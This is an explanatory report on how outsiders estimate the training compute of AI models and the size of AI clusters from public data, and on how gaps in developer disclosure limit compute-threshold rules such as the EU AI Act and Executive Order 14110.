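# Public data on the size of AI training clusters and models, and where it falls short for regulation

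## What is counted: chips, clusters and training compute

Several governments now decide which AI models carry extra legal duties by how much arithmetic it took to train them. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Other rules and proposals use the size of the computing site instead. Developers often publish neither figure, so much of what outsiders know comes from estimates, mainly those of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centers.

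An official can use public documents and commercially available satellite images to form a rough but usable picture of who is able to train a very large model. The public record of what developers have already trained is poor and has been getting poorer. The reasons are hard to follow without understanding the units, because published figures that look alike often measure different things.

### Operations, speeds and chips

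A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or group of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an older chip with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

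The A100 and Google's TPUs are AI chips, which are processors specialised for AI work. These chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds up the chips' peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI training, and divides the total by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) puts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips at about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion is based only on peak arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI cautions that chips have different strengths and weaknesses.

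No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A run's utilisation, the share of peak speed it achieves, is typically 30 to 50 percent.

Outsiders also measure sites by IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Power is convenient because substations and cooling units are visible from above, but it is only a loose guide to computing performance. Epoch AI ranks the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, as the world's largest by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts, but credits it with only 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has less power, 946 megawatts, but considerably more compute, 1,112,000 H100e. This is presumably because Amazon installs its own Trainium chips, while xAI has mostly bought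 from Nvidia. IT power also describes capacity, and average consumption at these sites is typically 60 to 80 percent of that.

People disagree about what "training compute" includes. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large dataset and then refine it, for example by fine-tuning on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. Excluding one small robotics model, the most they knew of was about 14 percent. The EU's rules include refinement as well. In 2024 the choice made little difference to most totals, but developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning. Two people can now report noticeably different numbers for the same model without either misreporting.

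### From chips to training compute

Four quantities are enough to work out a model's training compute from the hardware side:

Training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (roughly that of an H100 using 16-bit numbers), has a combined peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation, it delivers 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Over ten million seconds, a little under four months, that adds up to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the EU figure of 10²⁵.

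Outsiders usually don't know how long a training run lasted or what utilisation the chips achieved. If the same 10,000 chips ran for 30 days at 30 percent utilisation, the total would be about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they ran for 180 days at 50 percent, it would be about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So even with an exact chip count, an estimate could vary tenfold and fall on either side of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

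The size of a cluster limits what its operator could train in a given time, but it doesn't show what anyone actually trained. At the largest sites, that limit is now very high. If every chip at Colossus 2 could work on one training run, using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation, the run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 32 hours.

### Clusters, campuses and fleets

The first term of the equation covers only chips that can work on the same job. A cluster is a set of AI chips at one site, linked by networking fast enough for them to do this.

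The speed of the connections between chips matters because chips exchange large amounts of data throughout training. In the usual method, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the training data. Each group calculates how the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, should change. The groups must then average their proposed changes before any of them can begin the next step. A run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes takes up two terabytes. A single line carrying 100 gigabits per second would need 160 seconds to move it, while the calculation between two exchanges may last only seconds. A copy of a large model also does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many chips, which pass intermediate results back and forth within every step.

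Inside a building, an operator can give each chip its own fast link over a few metres of cable. Matching that capacity between cities means laying or leasing a lot of long-distance fibre, and the signals still arrive milliseconds late. Developers have therefore mostly kept each large run at one site. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes large-scale training as often requiring thousands of specialised chips in one high-performance cluster that draws a lot of power. But in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, and they thought companies might spread runs over several sites because no single site could supply that much power.

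A data center campus may hold one cluster or several. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other, as a rule of thumb less than 10 kilometres apart, with a common hardware owner or operator. The buildings "may or may not be networked together". Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds that operators can partition a facility among users or run many jobs there at once. Pilz and colleagues counted "AI supercomputers", each on one contiguous campus, so totals from the two datasets do not match site by site.

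Another measure counts all the chips a company owns or rents, across all locations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI rents from several cloud companies, so this total does not describe a single machine. In 2025, roughly half of its compute went to serving users and the other half to research and training.

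Ownership figures can mislead in the opposite direction, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. By this count, five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and an official who looked up OpenAI or Anthropic would find almost nothing. A developer can also rent out compute. SpaceXAI, one of the five developers whose use Epoch AI estimates, rents some of its capacity to two of the others, Anthropic and Google.

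Those five developers almost certainly have enough chips to train large models. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100e could support dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, at the same time, and even the smallest of the five fleets had about 615,000. The rest of the world is harder to judge, and it probably held more than half of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

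### Compute as a regulatory measure

Compute appeals to lawmakers for mostly practical reasons. Large training runs need thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. It is also much easier for sellers and cloud companies to refuse someone a physical chip than to withhold an algorithm or a copied dataset. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also cites the supply chain, in which a few firms dominate key steps in chip design and manufacture.

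Heim and Koessler stress that developers can estimate a run's compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, because they plan and budget their runs in advance. Compute also tracks the cost of a run. At the chip rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold would not affect universities and small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that an inspector could check a developer's figure without seeing the model, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. An official with only public information can't see those bills.

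The main objection to counting training compute is that it is only an indirect sign of what a model can do, and an even less direct sign of the harm it might cause. Heim and Koessler themselves say that compute correlates with the model's error rate on its training task, the error rate with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. All three correlations are imperfect, and risk also depends on who might misuse a model and how well society can absorb the damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

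MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool, found tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours when its users told it to look for them, including known biochemical agents. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train by the standards of large language models. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. According to research cited in the law journal article, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, developers could reach the same performance with a sixteenth of the compute.

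A newer complaint is that thresholds generally ignore inference, the computation a finished model performs when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many times. Even if the real saving is far smaller than a hundredfold, it would help developers who want to stay under a threshold.

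Heim and Koessler concede much of this but defend a narrower use of thresholds, as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of a model's capabilities would then determine what safeguards it needs. This seems a sufficient reply for models above the line, since a false alarm only means some paperwork and an evaluation for the developer. It is weaker for models below the line, because nobody will examine them and catch the mistake unless the law also lets the regulator single out a model for other reasons, as the EU's does. Still, it is hard to name a better first filter. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists, there is no standard method for them, and a developer can tune a model to a known benchmark more easily than it can train a strong model on little compute.

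### Missing sites and missing model figures

Regulators can only apply a threshold if they have the figures to compare with it, and public data omit many sites. Epoch AI covers 96 AI data centers, which it estimates held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. That is a great improvement on the 10 to 20 percent that Pilz and colleagues thought their dataset captured in March 2025, although the two projects do not count quite the same things.

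Figures for models are also missing, and the problem has got worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that training compute was among the topics on which they were most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and new companies may explain some of that fall, but not all of it, since AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, reported training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

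The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled that year, so it would be surprising if no developer had done a larger run since. More likely, outsiders have too little information to estimate the compute used in larger runs. A complete map of the world's data centers would not be enough to estimate it, because the map would show the number of chips but not how many of them trained a given model, for how long or at what utilisation.

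## Model training compute: from published figures to outside estimates

For much of the past decade, an outsider could often work out a model's training compute from the paper or blog post that introduced it, because developers tended to describe the model's size, its training data or the hardware, and sometimes all three. When OpenAI presented ImageGPT, a model that completes pictures, in 2020, it said that training the largest version had taken roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip over 2,500 days. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills the gaps in its data, estimates the total compute from that figure. It multiplies the chip-days by 86,400 seconds per day, the V100's peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

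Epoch AI's database of models grew out of this literature. Researchers first compiled it for the report *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and Epoch AI has added to it since. When its public data hub opened, the collection had just over 800 notable models. By 13 June 2026 the full database held 3,545 models, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. A model qualifies if reliable documents show that it exists and was trained. Staff flag some entries as notable, for instance because the model set a record on a recognised benchmark, had over a million monthly users or cost more than $1 million to train. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

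The database is most thorough for language and vision models released since 2018. It may be weaker on Chinese models because the team has more trouble finding Chinese-language documents. Epoch AI thinks this matters little for the largest ones. A bigger problem is that an entry need not include a compute figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023 had one.

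### Counting operations and chip-hours

Developers sometimes publish the total themselves, and then Epoch AI simply records it. Otherwise the best method is to count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the chips perform roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, or 2 FLOP per parameter. This is called the forward pass. During training, the chips must then work back through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter for each token:

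Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This method can be applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, because Meta published both inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

The other direct method uses the hardware equation from the previous section, with the number of chips and the duration combined into chip-hours. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for this model, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With utilisation between 30 and 50 percent, the total would be between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operation count falls inside that range and implies a utilisation of about 34 percent, which is ordinary for a run of this size. The two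 calculations have no inputs in common, so they would be unlikely to agree if both were badly wrong.

When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilisation. But counting can also introduce errors. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the type of network behind today's language models, reports a model with 213 million parameters, trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. That is 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding up the arithmetic layer by layer, Epoch AI gets only 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the tables that convert words into numbers, which Epoch AI counts as 62 million parameters but which take almost no arithmetic to use. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, these tables are a small fraction of the whole, so the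 formula works well.

Mixture-of-experts models are a more serious source of error. Each token passes through only some parts of the model, so the formula needs the number of active parameters. If a developer publishes only the total, and an eighth of the parameters are active, an analyst who uses the total will overstate the compute eightfold. Some papers also count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers count two, which halves the reported compute.

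An official comparing the database with a legal threshold also needs to check which column to use. The EU's rules count compute from both pre-training and fine-tuning, but Epoch AI's main figure covers only pre-training, including that of any existing model the developer built on. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately.

### What developers stopped publishing

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset make-up. The report cited competition and safety as the reasons. Both direct methods need at least some of those facts, so outsiders have had to rely on leaks. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, repeats figures that the research firm SemiAnalysis drew from leaked data: about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation,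 that comes to between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 would be over the EU threshold anywhere in that range, if the leaked figures are accurate.

Other developers followed. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. These are the inputs to the two formulas. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers released 80 without their training code and only 4 with open-source code. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably because some developers no longer report theirs. Stanford HAI suspects that the actual counts have kept growing.

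The survey also shows American models using more compute than Chinese ones, with the caveat that the comparison can't be fully substantiated for recent years because the American developers haven't reported their compute. Epoch AI has more trouble finding Chinese models, but it can often estimate their compute more easily because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have tended to publish the size of the model and the amount of training data.

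The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how quickly a developer can change how much it discloses. Meta, the source of the figures in the Llama example, lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and the French developer Mistral lost 37. Of the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta and OpenAI had the two best scores in 2023 and the two worst in 2025.

Wan and colleagues attribute much of the brief improvement in 2024 to a change in method. For that year's edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and several companies disclosed their training compute or hardware for the first time. So some of the secrecy seems to have been due to habit, or to nobody asking. But in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. The five large American companies that belong to the Frontier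 Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. The researchers guess that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain nothing from a high one.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither the size of the model nor the hardware, it still publishes test results, and models trained with more compute generally do better on tests. Epoch AI uses this relationship in reverse. For a model with unknown compute, Epoch AI proceeds as follows:

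1. It collects scores on benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and GPQA (difficult science questions), both for the unknown model and for models whose training compute is public.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the models with public figures, with compute on one axis and the score on the other. The curve flattens at both ends because very weak models score near chance and very strong ones near 100 percent.
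3. It finds the unknown model's score on each curve and reads off the matching amount of compute.
4. It takes the median of these readings as the estimate.

Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, to account for the better algorithms in recent models. This standard was reasonable for the leading models of 2024 but would overstate the compute of later ones.

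To test the method, Epoch AI repeatedly left out a model with known compute, fitted the curves to the others and estimated the omitted model's compute. In one trial it left out all the Llama 3 models.

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
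| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |

On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. This is reasonable for a method that uses only test scores, and accurate enough to plot a trend over ten years, but much less suitable for deciding whether a model is above a legal threshold. Five of the models in the table used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the method put two of them above that amount. The test may also overstate the method's accuracy, because it includes only models with openly available weights, while the method is mainly used on closed models.

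The method doesn't work well for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), which work through a problem at length before they answer. The curves assume that a higher score comes from more training compute, but a reasoning model gets part of its score from the computation it does while answering. Developers also give these models extra reinforcement learning, which uses little compute relative to the improvement it brings. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates, from limited data, that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Using the old curves for such a model could therefore give an estimate about ten times too high. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which excludes many of the strongest models released since o1, including most of those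 a regulator would want to ask about.

Analysts can sometimes estimate compute from the cost of training instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, and an hour on an H100 cost $2, which Epoch AI treats as the general market rate, Anthropic could have bought 15 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ from benchmark scores. For the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used similar comments from Anthropic to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range is wide because "a few tens of millions" could mean almost anything from $20 million to $90 million, and the price per hour is also uncertain.

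### Error bands and the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP

The database labels each record by the width of its 90 percent interval. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. For an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Confident interval runs from 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵, and the Speculative interval runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶, a thousandfold range. For the whole interval to lie above the EU's threshold, a Confident estimate must exceed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a Likely one must exceed 10²⁶ and a Speculative one must exceed 3.1 × 10²⁶.

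These labels are imprecise. Each describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests. When Epoch AI has studied a model closely, it often gives a narrower range. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of its analyses used 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and for Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video generator, the range was 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

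Epoch AI has also published a list of models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. To compile it, staff checked the models at the top of benchmark rankings, recent releases from developers with enough chips for such a training run, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They identified 33 such models and another 22 that were probably below the threshold but that they couldn't confidently rule out.

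The list is current only to mid-2025. It includes Claude Opus 4, from May of that year, but not Grok 4 or GPT-5, and the page still showed the same 33 models in late November 2026. It is therefore a poor guide to how many models are above the threshold today. It is now mainly useful as a record of how much outsiders knew about each model at the time.

Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. They cover two models each from Meta and xAI and one each from ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei, Nvidia and the start-up Inflection. None of the nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although those three companies made 19 of the models on the list. Epoch AI gave no number for eight models. It included OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, because they were probably built on something at least as capable as GPT-4o and because OpenAI had the chips for a run of that size. It included the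 video generators Sora and Veo 2 on the grounds that they produce better results than Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP, and that their makers had plenty of hardware.

These inferences are sensible and most are probably right, but they would be hard to defend against a developer's lawyer, and a few entries are very close to the threshold. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold. Epoch AI instead listed the model at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount Inflection had reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 performed better and so had presumably used at least as much. Either figure could be correct, and the legal result would depend on which one a regulator accepted.

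Epoch AI also counts a base model and the versions developers fine-tuned from it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, would be a single entry on the list. A regulator might count every released version separately, which would give a longer list.

There is no newer count, but there are forecasts. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. The paper also considers a moving threshold that captures every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This threshold would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year, but applying it would require knowing the size of the largest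 run, which is no longer public.

The first of these forecasts is about to come due, but outsiders can't properly check it. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, with Grok 4 still to come. If the number of published estimates stays far below 30, developers may have trained fewer very large models than expected, or they may only have disclosed less about them.

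### GPT-5 and the limits of extrapolation

Estimating a model's undisclosed training compute from past trends can give a figure that is far too high. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and OpenAI used to increase it about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, but it almost certainly used far less. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

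Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for the refinement that follows it. Then they found that reasoning techniques made refinement far more productive, so that tripling its compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Tripling it also cost little, because refinement still used so little compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer using the new methods could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on refinement and match a model built with $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of refinement.

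OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, because refining a bigger model requires more experiments and more suitable training problems, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. The experiments take up a large part of its research compute, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its compute figures for individual models.

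This account is plausible and fits what is known about OpenAI's hardware, but it is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published a figure for either model. Even the estimate for GPT-4.5 is uncertain. Epoch AI's list puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the $200 million that Epoch AI later used for the model's pre-training would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice as much, at $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation. The ranking of the two models is more certain than either estimate, because the argument for it depends mostly on how OpenAI divided its effort.

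Whichever figure is closer, a regulator who had extrapolated from earlier GPTs would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's compute, probably by a factor of more than seven. Epoch AI expected the savings to run out within about a year, because refinement was growing so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total, and it predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. A regulator who took GPT-5 as the start of a flatter trend could therefore just as easily have guessed much too low for later models.

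The case also shows a problem of definition, which gets harder as developers use models to train other models. Suppose a company trains a very large model, never sells it and uses it only to write training material for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute for the larger one. The answer could change the figure tenfold, and an outsider who doesn't know the larger model exists wouldn't think to ask.

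### The models of 2026 and unreleased models

Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is still the largest estimate that Epoch AI treats as established, and the institute does not appear to have published a comparable figure for any closed model of 2026. On 4 December 2026, the ten newest items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* covered chips, spending, data centers and tests of finished models, and none estimated the compute used to train a model. Some individual commentators have guessed at totals above 10²⁷ FLOP for the year's leading models, whereas You had expected no pre-training run of that size before 2027. The public evidence is not good enough to determine who is right.

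Outsiders know a good deal about other aspects of AI computing in 2026. Epoch AI estimates, for instance, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. But that sum covers everything Anthropic does with its chips, so it is consistent with one very large training run, several moderate ones or heavy customer use.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of figure, the perplexity of the company's base models, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (lower is better). He proposed it as a common yardstick for safety standards. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the results hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improve sharply up to GPT-6.2. This pattern agrees with the account of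 GPT-5, in which OpenAI made most of its progress after pre-training, and suggests pre-training has since become important again.

Perplexity can't replace a compute figure, however. A model may predict text better because its developer used more compute, better data or a better algorithm, and the published number doesn't separate them. It also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pre-training. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because each splits text into tokens in its own way, and OpenAI concedes that it measured on a fairly small amount of text. Converting the published values into FLOP would raise the same problem as with benchmark scores.

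OpenAI's graph also included an unreleased internal model that had a better result than GPT-6.2. Outsiders rarely learn even that much about unreleased models. Epoch AI's database leaves out models that developers have never revealed, and those they do reveal may be added months after training ended. In 2025 Epoch AI thought it likely that the public would generally know of the largest models at any given time, while smaller ones might go unnoticed. The reasoning is that a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will want to sell it. This reasoning is weaker if a developer can profit from an unreleased model by using it for its own research or to produce training data for cheaper models. No one knows how many models are missing from the public record, because some leave no public trace.

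The reasons for secrecy are mainly commercial. Pachocki wrote that publishing the perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Publishing training compute would reveal similar information, because a rival that knew both a model's compute and its test scores could see how much performance the developer got from each FLOP, and so how good its methods were. OpenAI's other stated reason in 2023, safety, is harder to assess. Details of the architecture or training method could help someone copy a dangerous model, but it isn't obvious how the compute total alone would.

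Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make companies more open about compute, and little in the record since 2023 suggests otherwise. The commercial objection to disclosure is weaker if companies report confidentially to a regulator, who could compare the figure with a threshold without showing it to competitors.

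## Thresholds and reporting duties adopted since 2023

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required confidential reports on large models and, separately, on large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, both now in force, set thresholds for the compute used to train a model but not for the size of a cluster. New York's RAISE Act will do the same when it takes effect in January 2027.

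### Executive Order 14110

The text in the Federal Register (2023) required developers to report to the Department of Commerce any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The report covered the developer's training plans and security measures, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

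Separately, anyone who acquired, built or owned a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines stood in a single data center, shared networking of over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second.

The order didn't say which number format to use when working out that maximum, and the answer in H100s depends heavily on it:

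- With 16-bit numbers, an H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the threshold is about 101,000 chips.
- With 8-bit numbers, the peak is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the threshold is about 50,500 chips.
- Nvidia also advertises a doubled 8-bit speed that relies on "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. At that speed about 25,300 chips would be enough.

The owner of 60,000 H100s could therefore have argued that the duty didn't apply. A developer couldn't argue this about a model, because training a given model on a given dataset takes about the same number of operations in either format, although the chips finish sooner with 8-bit numbers.

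The two thresholds were roughly matched, since a cluster that just met the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need about 29 days at 40 percent utilisation to perform 10²⁶ operations. Today's largest sites far exceed the cluster threshold. Colossus 2 has about 22 times the threshold speed, counted in 8-bit operations.

Cluster rules and model rules also put the reporting duty on different companies. The owner of a cluster, often a cloud company, has to report the hardware even if nobody trains a large model on it. Model rules require a report from the developer, which may own no chips. Officials can check a cluster report against satellite images and power permits. Model reports are much harder to check because the number of operations used in training appears only in the developer's records and, in part, in its cloud provider's bills.

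The order combined the two tests for foreign customers. It directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations on a qualifying cluster. A training run spread over several smaller sites would not have met that definition.

### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

Commerce first sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By September it had initial answers from major AI developers and compute providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers and Cloud Computing*. That month the department proposed requiring regular reports.

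The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would have required companies to notify Commerce every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that they planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

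Commerce also raised the networking speed in the definitions to 300 gigabits per second, excluded sparsity and specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. It dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. But it didn't specify whether to count operations on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so the threshold could still have meant either 50,000 or 100,000 H100s.

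The department expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It would have treated everything they submitted as confidential. Under the Defense Production Act, which authorized the survey, the government may publish such information only if the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

Comments on the Commerce Department's proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked the executive order behind it three months later. Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. In May 2025 it also dropped a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of AI chips and of the parameters of some advanced closed models. Companies never had to comply with that rule's main requirements (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In March 2026 the department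 also withdrew a draft rule on chip exports.

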